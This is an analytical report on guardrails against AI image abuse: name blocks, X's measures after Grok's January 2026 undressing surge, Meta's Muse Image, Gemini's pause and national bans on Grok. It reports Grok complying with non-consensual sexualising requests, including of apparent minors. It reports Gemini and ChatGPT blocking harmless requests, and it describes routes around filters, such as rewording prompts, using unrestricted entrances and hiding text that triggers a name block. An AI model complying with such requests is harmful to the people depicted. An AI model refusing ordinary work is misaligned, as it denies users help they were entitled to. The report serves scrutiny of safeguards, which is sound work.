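In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony AI tested how well existing filters handle descriptions. In March 2026 they sent fourteen image models 1,809 prompts about 201 subjects, including celebrities, cartoon characters and company logos. A third of the prompts named the subject, and the rest only described its appearance. All eleven commercial services refused some requests, at widely differing rates, but every model readily produced recognisable subjects. The test concerned intellectual property, and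 a recognisable picture of an actor isn't abuse in itself, but the results show that a service can refuse some requests for a celebrity and still be able to depict one.

Google's published rules describe checking the finished image as well as the prompt. This second check can catch an image of a celebrity whom the user described without naming. But it needs pictures of the protected person for comparison, and a company is unlikely to have those for a schoolgirl whose classmates are making fakes of her.

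Generator blocks can also stop requests that would protect the person, such as anonymising their face. *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image models, describes asking a commercial GPT-based service to make the face in a picture of Taylor Swift unidentifiable. When the request was reworded as face de-identification, the service rejected it under its public-figure rule. The example covers only one picture and one service.

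#### Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, in September 2025. Users could control whether others put them in videos, but the app also let people depict many celebrities and historical figures without explicit consent. Within three weeks, fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. had spread across social media. Some showed him stealing from a grocery store or fleeing the police, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*.

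After King's estate complained, OpenAI and the estate announced on 16 October that the company would pause depictions of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. The pause stopped new videos from Sora but couldn't remove those already in circulation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reported that somebody posted a fake of King swearing during his most famous speech directly beneath OpenAI's announcement on X.

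OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but decided that families should have the final say. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) noted that other estates could ask for the same treatment. Protection therefore depended on someone complaining on the person's behalf. At the time of the King announcement, NPR listed Malcolm X, Princess Diana and John F. Kennedy among the people users had been able to depict. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that the approach was "asking forgiveness, not permission".

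The announcement tied the pause to better safeguards but did not define when they would be good enough to end it. This mattered much less five months later, when OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing the whole Sora app. Videos of public figures had remained a problem in the meantime, and Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) also mentions a crackdown on videos of Michael Jackson. But the closure is weak evidence that name blocks had failed. Downloads had already fallen by 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and a company can have commercial reasons to drop an app that people are leaving.

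#### "David Mayer" in ChatGPT

A year earlier, in late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot broke off with an error whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. OpenAI hadn't announced any such block. Users soon found that "Brian Hood", "Jonathan Turley", "Jonathan Zittrain", "David Faber" and "Guido Scorza" had the same effect. A hard-coded filter outside the language model was interrupting the replies, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). The filter covered only ChatGPT, so developers who used OpenAI's models directly could still get answers about all of these people.

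Ars Technica traced the filter to a 2023 dispute, unrelated to sexual images, with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that Hood had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed other people's misconduct. The dispute ended that April, but his name still stopped ChatGPT from responding in December 2024. The filter was a crude but thorough remedy, since it prevented ChatGPT from telling the true story about Hood as well as the false one.

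The reasons for blocking the other names are less certain. Turley, a law professor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. Zittrain, who studies internet governance, had made no complaint or request. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argues that no one outside OpenAI knows why each name was on the list, and calls the method cheap but "hardly sustainable, scalable or (importantly), sensible". OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days of the publicity and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The other five names stayed blocked.

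### Who bears the cost

Blocking a name also harms other people who share it, and they gain nothing from the block. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. A real David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had payments frozen and travel disrupted until his death in 2023 because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used the same name as an alias, his family told The New York Times (*Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*). OpenAI wouldn't say whether ChatGPT's block on the name was connected to his case. Blocking a search term for a weekend is a minor nuisance by comparison, but the professor's case shows that a crude name match can affect someone for years if nobody is responsible for removing it.

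Blocking a name restricts satire and commentary most in generators. A block on King's likeness stops the racist videos, but it also stops a history teacher's reconstruction of a march or a sketch that mocks a politician for misquoting him. People can still make these things by other means, so the loss is smaller than under a legal ban. A block is also easier to justify where no better rule exists, as with King, because filters have trouble distinguishing a respectful video of him from an insulting one. For sexual images, a better rule is to refuse to undress any real person. This rule still allows ordinary pictures of celebrities and also covers people whose names nobody has thought to put on a list.

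Blocking a name in search hides news about the abuse as well as the abuse itself. Journalists, researchers and worried relatives get the same error as everyone else. The error can also attract news coverage, which may lead more people to look for the images on that site or others. X's message told users to retry and said the failure wasn't their fault, but didn't give the reason. A notice explaining the block would at least have kept ordinary users from wondering whether the site was broken.

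A block also gives attackers something to exploit. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a picture containing the name "David Mayer" in almost invisible lettering could make ChatGPT stop without the user understanding why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages. The same weakness could be more serious in search. If a platform reliably blocked a victim's name after a flood of fake nudes, someone could flood it with fake nudes of a political candidate to make the candidate unsearchable in the week before an election.

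Blocking a victim's name makes her harder to find. On Sunday 28 January 2024, while the block was in force, Swift was on the field in Baltimore after a championship football game, an event that many people would have wanted to look up. Her fans had spent days posting ordinary pictures of her to drown out the fakes, and the block also made those harder to find under her name. Swift could lose two days of search on one platform without much harm. A musician with a few thousand followers, or a woman whose customers find her through her name, could lose income because of somebody else's abuse. Turley, who had not asked OpenAI for anything, complained of being "effectively erased" by the program whose output had earlier defamed him.

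Victims and their supporters also use search to find copies to report. Some of Swift's fans told NBC that their mass reporting had brought the images down. If a platform blocks a name for everyone, they lose this tool. The platform can avoid much of that by giving the victim, or someone she chooses, a working search and direct contact with the moderators. It should also ask whether she wants the block at all, which may not be possible in the first hours but is over a weekend.

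## Limiting who can generate what: Grok in January 2026

In January 2026, X users replied to other people's pictures and asked Grok to undress whoever was in them. Blocking a woman's name doesn't protect her from this, because the user already has her photograph. X responded by limiting which users could make requests, and six days later it restricted the content of those requests.

### From a new function to a flood

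Grok could make sexual images well before the outbreak. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's own website that allowed nudity, and requests on X to undress people grew through December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. On 28 December, Grok's account on X posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. The next day, X gave users a new function for altering real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

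Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another that combined a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok's account posted. The total rose from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts to more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, an increase of about fourteen times, to roughly 20,000 an hour.

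*Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report on the outbreak, found recognisable public figures in only 6% of 20,000 images (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the post above. A woman could therefore find an altered version of her photograph directly beneath the original.

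X began with warnings. On 3 January Musk said that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Three days later X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. An outbreak like this brings a platform traffic as well as criticism, which gives it a commercial reason to delay acting.

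Overnight on 8–9 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. The surge had by then lasted about nine days, and Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok had posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. On the evening of 14 January in the US (15 January in Europe), X announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also announced a geoblock on generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok altogether.

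### A paywall, a content rule and a geoblock

A paywall restricts a function to people who pay for it. It should reduce abuse by removing most users at once, deterring people who wouldn't pay a monthly fee to do something cruel, and linking each request to a payment. It doesn't change what the generator will make for the remaining users. It is also a coarse measure because it excludes non-subscribers who only want harmless images.

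The paywall probably interfered with harmless use much less than a name block does. AI Forensics estimates that verified users, who on X are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the change. About half of all images in its sample showed people in minimal attire. If subscribers and non-subscribers wanted the same mix of pictures, the paywall stopped about one other image for each image of someone in minimal attire. In the invented example of blocking a famous woman's name in search, the ratio was 54 to 1. Many of the excluded users could also still make harmless pictures in Grok's free app, but abusers could switch to the app too.

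A content rule bars everyone from generating a certain type of picture. The service can check the wording of a request, the uploaded photograph or the finished image before anyone sees it. X's rule required detecting both a real person and revealing clothing. It was the most precise of the three measures, but it didn't take consent into account, so a woman who wanted to try a swimsuit on her own photograph would be refused, just as a stranger using her photograph would be.

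The rule also did not cover abuse unrelated to revealing clothes. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as showing them as a ballerina, and men who then asked it to put the same girl in a Nazi uniform or give her a degrading disability. AI Forensics adds the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab. Nor did the rule cover all revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account afterwards ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

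X could have let users edit only photographs they had posted themselves. If image requests followed the pattern in Bouchaud's sample, this would have stopped nearly all of them without any judgement about clothing. Friends could no longer have edited each other's photographs as a harmless joke, and an abuser could still have posted a stolen photograph as their own. But the edited image would no longer have appeared in replies to the victim.

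A geoblock relies on an estimate of each user's location, usually from their internet address and sometimes from account or phone settings. It suits a company that wants to obey one country's law without imposing it on the rest of the world. But X's version depended on the location of the person making the image rather than that of the person depicted, who suffers the harm. A user in a country without such a law could still alter a photograph of a woman in a country that has one, and she could see the result there.

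CIR found some indication of location for sixteen of the twenty most active accounts in its one-hour sample. They were spread over at least ten countries, and only two appeared to be in Europe, one in Britain and one in Spain. A geoblock covering Britain and the EU would have stopped only those two of the sixteen. The sample is tiny, though, and location data can mislead. For example, one account listed in the US had connected through the Russian version of X's Android app. X didn't specify which countries its block covered, so outsiders couldn't check whether it worked where X intended it to.

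### Counting sexual images

Newspapers reported two large estimates of the sexual images, 1.8 million and 3 million. They come from different definitions as well as different methods.

The lower estimate comes from Conger and colleagues. They ran 525,000 images from 1–7 January through two AI models, one to find pictures containing women and the other to classify those pictures as sexual or not, then checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

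The higher estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok made over eleven days from 29 December. The tool labelled 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all the images, that rate gives slightly more than 3 million, including images of men and children. CCDH's figure for women alone is almost 2 million, close to the newspaper's 1.8 million, although CCDH's covers two more days.

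The estimate of three million sexualised images depends much more on CCDH's definition than on sampling error, which is less than one percentage point either way for 20,000 randomly chosen images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, so an ordinary beach portrait qualified. CCDH didn't examine the requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell how many pictures began as real photographs, how many of those were already revealing, or whether the person had agreed. The number of abusive images is probably lower than three million.

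The estimate for children is based on far fewer cases. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338. Even if every image was classified correctly, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error. This range hardly matters for a decision about emergency measures, because even the lowest figure is intolerable.

Bouchaud measured something narrower than CCDH did. He used an AI model to check whether each of the 20,000 images, which came from 25 December to 1 January, showed a person in minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini. 53% did, and 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. About 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images, so the practice had already spread well beyond a few prolific abusers.

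Genevieve Oh's 24-hour count gave the highest share of sexual images. Nolan reports that Oh recorded roughly 6,700 of them an hour, 85% of all the images in the count. That implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour, less than half the average in the newspaper's data. Oh may have captured only part of Grok's output or measured a quieter day, so applying the 85% to the 4.4 million would be unreliable.

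### What changed after the restrictions

By 13–14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images Grok posted, and that most bikini requests later went unanswered.

Reuters got a very different result when it tested the chatbot itself. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the US and Britain, submitted photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to put the person in a sexual or humiliating pose. They often added an invented story that the subject had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of the 45, the reporters had said the subject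 was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

The reporters tried again on 27–28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. Compliance had fallen from 82% to 67%, but Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. The drop is weak evidence of improvement, because if nothing had changed and each request was independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

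Some requests failed without a clear refusal. Grok gave no answer, returned a generic error or produced a picture of somebody else. It called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all the identical or nearly identical requests Reuters gave them, so a general filter against this kind of editing was feasible in January 2026. Reuters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test doesn't show how Grok would have responded to those.

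These findings are compatible because AI Forensics and Reuters measured different things. AI Forensics measured the share of sexual pictures among the images Grok posted publicly on X, a share that depends on what people ask for as well as what the generator refuses. Reuters measured how often the chatbot complied with abusive requests.

A low share of sexual images in public output is good for people on X that week, but it doesn't show that the generator has become safe, because the share also depends on how many requests are sexual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 requests in 100 are sexual, and the generator grants 8 of those and all 90 others. Sexual images are then about 8% of the output (8 of 98), even though four in five sexual requests succeed. If 50 requests in 100 are sexual, the same generator grants 40 of them, and the share rises to 44% (40 of 90).

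Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, which gives a second reason for the gap. Users there could still make sexual images in private, and a count of posts on X would not include them.

### One generator with several entrances

In mid-January people could reach Grok's image tools by addressing its public account on X, opening the Grok tab in X, using the editing function on pictures in X, or going to Grok's separate website or app. The rules X announced varied by route. Gizmodo tried several of these routes with a free account (*Elon Musk's X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*), and The Washington Times (2026) tried the editing function on 15 January.

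| Entrance | Paywall | Content rule | Geoblock where illegal | What testers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly ignored bikini requests, still produced leotards and one-piece suits (Conger and colleagues) |
| Grok tab inside X | Not in practice | Not announced | Yes | Free users could generate images (Gizmodo) |
| Editing function on pictures in X | Not in practice | Unclear | Unclear | Free users could still alter pictures (The Washington Times) |
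| Grok's website and app | No | No | No | Sexual images of real people, including nudity (Gizmodo, AI Forensics) |

The least restricted way to use Grok also produced the most extreme material. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported to French regulators some images of people who appeared to be minors. The conversations show that Grok could still make sexual images almost a week after X announced the content rule. They weren't a random sample, so they can't show what share of all Grok use was sexual.

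When X introduced the paywall, CIR pointed out that Grok's website needed no login. The site's age check, where one appeared, was a box to tick. The paywall therefore took away the easy route for casual users who had been copying a joke from the replies, but determined users could still generate images on the website.

Closing only the public account was still worthwhile, because an image that Grok posts beneath a woman's photograph humiliates her in front of her followers and shows other users how to do the same. If X had time to close only one route on the first day, this was the right one. Leaving the others open a week later is harder to excuse, because the same corporate group ran both the platform and the generator.

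A company can avoid much of this by putting the restriction in the generator instead of in each product that uses it. The restriction then also covers any way of reaching the generator that the company has forgotten or that another team adds later. This is more likely to disrupt legitimate work, such as a paying business's use of the image model to make swimwear ads, but the company can make exceptions for such customers once the emergency is under control.

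### Which measure did the work

The figure for verified users gives a rough estimate of how much the paywall alone could have reduced output. If non-subscribers had stopped and subscribers had carried on, Grok's output on X would have fallen by 78%, from about 490,000 images a day to about 108,000. That is still about three times the daily average before the surge. The true number would be higher if people subscribed to continue, and lower if the fad was already fading.

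A paywall should mainly reduce the number of images, not change what they show. If subscribers had wanted the same pictures as everyone else, about half of the remaining images would still have shown minimal attire. That share fell below 10%, which suggests that something besides the paywall also changed.

X's content rule would explain the change in the mix better than the paywall does if the filter was already running on 13 January. X announced the rule on the evening of 14 January, when the period that AI Forensics measured was ending, but it may have turned the filter on earlier. X told users that it had already "implemented" the measures, and the European Commission had acknowledged "additional measures" before X's statement, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

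Users may also have changed their requests. Musk's posts had started a fad that may have faded on its own. Two weeks of condemnation in the press, and interest from police and regulators, could have scared off some users and made others tire of the joke. Subscribers may have become more careful once X stressed that it could identify them, in which case the paywall contributed to the change in the mix. Because there was no comparable group of users without the restrictions, nobody outside X can tell how much each cause contributed to the fall.

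X could largely settle the matter using its records. The filter worked if sexual requests stayed common while refusals jumped, but if requests mostly stopped before refusals rose, interest had faded or users had become cautious. Comparing subscribers with non-subscribers day by day around 9 January would show how much the paywall contributed. X could have learned more by introducing the paywall a few hours earlier in some randomly chosen places, but delaying protection for an experiment would be wrong when children are among the victims.

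### Was the paywall charging for abuse?

The British prime minister's office called the paywall "insulting" to victims and said it turned a tool for making unlawful images into "a premium service". AI Forensics also complains that X profited from the restriction instead of removing the capability. This is hard to dispute in the case of subscribers, because before 14 January a subscription to X bought access to a function that would digitally undress a stranger on request.

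X defended the paywall as a way to hold abusers accountable. CIR shared the critics' objection but thought X was partly right, because subscribers leave billing details and can't easily return under a new account after a ban. Ajder was unconvinced. He told Nolan that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that offenders are identified only after the image exists. CIR acknowledged that X accepts cryptocurrency, which can hide the payer, but expected that having to pay even this way would deter casual users.

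Both arguments can be right about different users. Someone who joins in because everybody else is doing it probably won't set up an anonymous payment to continue, but someone conducting a campaign against a former partner might. CIR's evidence that a few accounts made a substantial part of the requests strengthens Ajder's objection, since those users had the strongest motive to get around a payment check.

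Many users had also been identifiable already, and that had not stopped them. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, was among the victims. She told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. Identifying abusers helps victims only if someone acts on the information, and St. Clair objected that the paywall left victims to report the abuse and police to track down the offenders.

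xAI may not have had the staff to do so. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The number of paying accounts that X suspended or reported to the police would be much better evidence for the accountability argument than the fact that X held their card details.

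The paywall was defensible as a stopgap on the night of 8 January, because X could impose it at once and a filter might not have been ready. But it was a poor solution to the problem as a whole, and it became harder to justify with each of the six days before X announced the content rule.

### What regulators have decided

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It called X's mid-January restrictions "a welcome development" but kept the case open. In October it narrowed the case to focus on whether X met its duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

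Ofcom set aside the separate duties to protect children from harmful but legal content. Its investigators had found that some age-restricted pornography on X was open to accounts that hadn't proved their age, and X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. The flaw was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had met those duties and may return to them.

Under the remaining duties, X must minimise the time that illegal content stays up and remove it swiftly once aware of it. At its last update, on 14 October, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

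The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. PPC Land reports that the Commission will examine whether X sent it a risk assessment for Grok before adding the chatbot's functions to the platform. The case therefore focuses more on X's preparations than on its response in the first week of January. It had produced no outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One report described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

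Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found in June that the deepfakes broke federal privacy law (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has yet ruled on whether X should have acted before 8 January.

The British and European cases also have a gap like the one in X's restrictions. AI Forensics says that the Digital Services Act doesn't currently cover Grok's separate website and apps, and CIR reads the British law in much the same way. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by restricting a function on its social network while leaving it available on a separate website or app. Vergnolle argues that X can't easily exclude Grok from its risk assessments, because the chatbot is either part of X or a related system.

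A newer EU rule, which bans AI "nudification" tools, may apply to the generator more directly. It took effect in the first week of December 2026 as part of the AI Act, which regulates AI systems as products whether or not they are built into a social network. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will achieve much unless regulators vigorously enforce existing ones.

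## Switching off a feature or a whole service

X's restrictions on Grok only worked if X classified users, requests and locations correctly, and they didn't cover every way of accessing the chatbot. Turning off image generation altogether would have avoided both problems, but it would also have blocked all harmless images.

### What a full shutdown gains and costs

A service that switches off image generation doesn't need a classifier to judge whether a picture shows a real person, whether that person is an adult or whether they agreed. Abusers can't get around the shutdown by rewording their requests. Turning the function off in the generator itself also makes it unavailable through any interface.

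Outsiders can easily check whether a shutdown is complete. One successful request proves that it isn't, and a failed request through each known way of reaching the feature or service is good evidence that it is. Filters are much harder to check. Reuters sent Grok 98 requests over two rounds in January 2026 and couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything between them.

A shutdown stops every legitimate use of the function. Other products that depend on it may also stop working. And because a shutdown affects everyone, users who miss the function and managers who see traffic falling push to restore it before a better safeguard is ready.

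### Meta's Muse Image, July 2026

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image in its Meta AI assistant. One function let users tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person in a new picture, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta had turned the function on for all public accounts, so anyone who objected had to opt out.

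Reports differ on whether people would have known that someone had used their face. Axios wrote that Meta sent no notice, while Android Authority wrote that Meta had said it would notify creators. A CNET reporter's test supports Axios. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026), the reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, and the colleague did not know until told.

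Most of the objections concerned consent. The campaign group Public Citizen called the function an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the talent agency CAA wanted documented consent before anyone used a person's likeness. AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026) describes many posts explaining how to opt out. These critics cited no count of abusive images, and Meta said the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. On the afternoon of 10 July, Meta announced in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that the function had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

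Regulators may have contributed to Meta's decision to retract the feature. Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* cites a report that the Indian government planned to examine whether the tool complied with the country's deepfake rules. Clara Fulks, who runs a digital literacy consultancy, told the outlet that Meta has a big presence in India. The timing is consistent with regulatory pressure, but Meta's statement mentioned only feedback.

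Meta could justify the withdrawal without proof of widespread abuse because it took little away from users. The function was three days old, so hardly anyone could have come to rely on it, and people who wanted pictures with willing friends had an alternative. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* describes a separate feature in which people choose whether only they, their mutual followers or any user may add them to generated images. Meta could have kept tagging and made it opt-in, as the actors' union wanted, but removing it was quicker and settled the complaint about the default.

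Muse Image itself continued to power more than 30 effects for Instagram Stories and image generation in WhatsApp chats, and Meta still planned to bring it to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers. Users could also still upload a photograph of a particular person and have the model put that person into a new image, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers*. Withdrawing the tagging tool therefore removed the easiest way to use a stranger's face, but someone who had a copy of the photograph could still try uploading it, with only Meta's content filters to stop them.

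Fulks told Straight Arrow News that "remixing" other users' content also remained on by default, and that Meta had not removed pictures made while tagging was live. Meta didn't answer the outlet's questions, so both points rest largely on Fulks's account. According to PPC Land, Meta's announcement gave no figures for how many images users had made or how many accounts they had drawn on, so nobody outside the company can tell how many images remain from the three days of tagging.

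### How long a "temporary" pause can last

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, a feature it had launched three weeks earlier. It was responding to inaccurate pictures rather than abuse. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* gives the date of the shutdown as 22 February.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not made exceptions for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for particular historical settings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, promised significant improvement and "extensive testing" before the function returned, but set no date and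 no standard for the tests.

The pause lasted about six months. Google announced on 28 August 2024 that it would begin restoring images of people, starting with an early version in English for paying subscribers. A staged return lets a company find remaining faults while few people can run into them. It suits inaccurate output better than abuse, because a single subscriber can use the feature to humiliate somebody. After an abuse emergency, it would be safer to restore the feature first to testers recruited to attack the new safeguards.

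Google could wait for a repair partly because it had turned off so little. Gemini still answered questions, and the pause covered only pictures of people. A company that shuts down a whole product will have more trouble waiting that long. The narrow pause still inconvenienced users. A teacher who wanted an illustration of a busy market, for example, had to go elsewhere for half a year.

### National blocks on Grok

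A government usually can't turn off one function of a foreign chatbot directly. It can order the company to do so, or it can block the whole chatbot within the country. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked access in January 2026.

| Country | Access blocked | Access restored | Length | Grounds for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, conditionally | 22 days | A written commitment from X |
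| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days | X's confirmation that safeguards were in place |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days | A pledge from xAI and an official check |

Indonesia relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation that lets the government restrict platforms for failing to moderate prohibited content, according to Antara, the state news agency. The ministry also summoned X to explain how it would prevent further misuse. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the ministry had initially found that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photographs of Indonesian residents.

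Before Malaysia imposed its restriction, its regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical protections and citing the country's communications law. Bernama reported that X's replies of 7 and 9 January dealt mainly with how users could report images. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said the case might also involve breaches of the Online Safety Act, and that the length of the restriction would depend on how far X complied with Malaysian law.

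Officials in the Philippines treated Grok's undressing function as a cybercrime, in the category of online sexual abuse and exploitation of children (Trajano, *Grok*, 2026). The telecoms regulator blocked access within 24 hours of the government's request (Manila Bulletin, *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI after xAI issues safety pledge*, 2026). In his commentary on the three bans, Trajano argues that all three countries could act quickly because they already had legal powers and practical experience from blocking pornography and gambling sites. Countries without such powers and experience would probably need longer.

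#### What the blocks missed

The blocks stopped legitimate uses of Grok and may still have missed much of the abuse. They were aimed at Grok as a whole, so people who used it to translate a letter or write a program lost it along with those who used it to undress strangers. Bernama reported that Fahmi told reporters Malaysia's restriction covered only Grok, not the rest of X. An internet provider can block Grok's own website, but X encrypts its traffic, so the provider generally can't see whether somebody on X is reading the news or sending Grok a photograph. A block by internet providers would therefore have missed the public replies that had caused most of the outcry, unless X itself cut off Grok's account in these countries.

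Like X's own geoblock, a national block couldn't stop people abroad from altering photographs of Malaysian or Indonesian women. Trajano warns that users may also get around bans, and that bans may push harmful material into less regulated places. Trajano gives no figures for Grok, so research on earlier state blocks is a better guide to how many people get around a ban.

#### Loose conditions for lifting

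All three governments said they would restore access once the companies had improved their safeguards, but they differed in what they accepted as proof. Renato Paraiso of the Philippine cybercrime agency said officials had examined xAI's safeguards and found them satisfactory, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Yet the agency announced that it would lift the ban before holding the formal meeting with xAI that was meant to settle the terms, according to Manila Bulletin.

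Indonesia was slower and more guarded. ContentAsia reported on 26 January that the country had already restored access, but the ministry didn't announce this until 1 February. According to Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, the ministry called the restoration conditional and treated X's letter as a basis for evaluation rather than as proof. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* adds that access would remain under strict supervision. This is a sensible way to lift a block when a government can't inspect the generator, provided that somebody then tests it.

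In late January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks, Grok still complied with about two-thirds of the abusive requests in Reuters' second test. The reporters were in the US and Britain, so Grok may have behaved differently in Malaysia or the Philippines. The Independent reported that neither country's agency answered Reuters' request for comment. The agencies would have had a much firmer basis for lifting the blocks if they had run a small test of their own and published the number of requests and refusals.

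#### Did the blocks change X's conduct?

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) shows that X's paywall was in force by 9 January, before any of the three blocks, so none of them can have caused it, although Malaysia's first notice might have contributed. X announced its rule against revealing edits on 14 January, after the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks but before the Philippine one, which therefore cannot have caused it.

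The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks may have hastened the 14 January rule, but X was also under pressure from several larger markets at the time. By 11 January it had assured the Indian government that it would comply with Indian law and had blocked about 3,500 pieces of content, according to government sources quoted in LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. We can't tell which of these pressures mattered most without X's internal messages.

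There is somewhat better evidence that the blocks changed how X dealt with regulators. Before the block, X had answered two notices from Malaysia with replies about user reports. Bernama reported that X's representatives met the ministry and the MCMC ten days into the block, and that X then confirmed it had installed the required safeguards. These may have been the measures X had announced worldwide on 14 January, in which case Malaysia gained a direct answer but no extra protection.

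The Philippine block is the most likely to have changed the product. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes* (2026) reports that xAI agreed to remove Grok's ability to make deepfakes and pornographic content for the local market. That promise went well beyond X's rule on revealing clothes. If xAI kept it, the block achieved something that two weeks of worldwide criticism had not. Sending Grok the same requests from Manila and London would have been an easy way to check whether xAI had kept its promise.

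### Choosing the narrowest switch that covers every route

A company can switch off functions more selectively than a government can, and should disable as little as possible while still blocking every route to the harmful function. Disabling too much hurts harmless users and adds to the pressure to restore the function, while missing a route lets abusers carry on. The table applies this to a chatbot that can make and edit images and post them on a social network.

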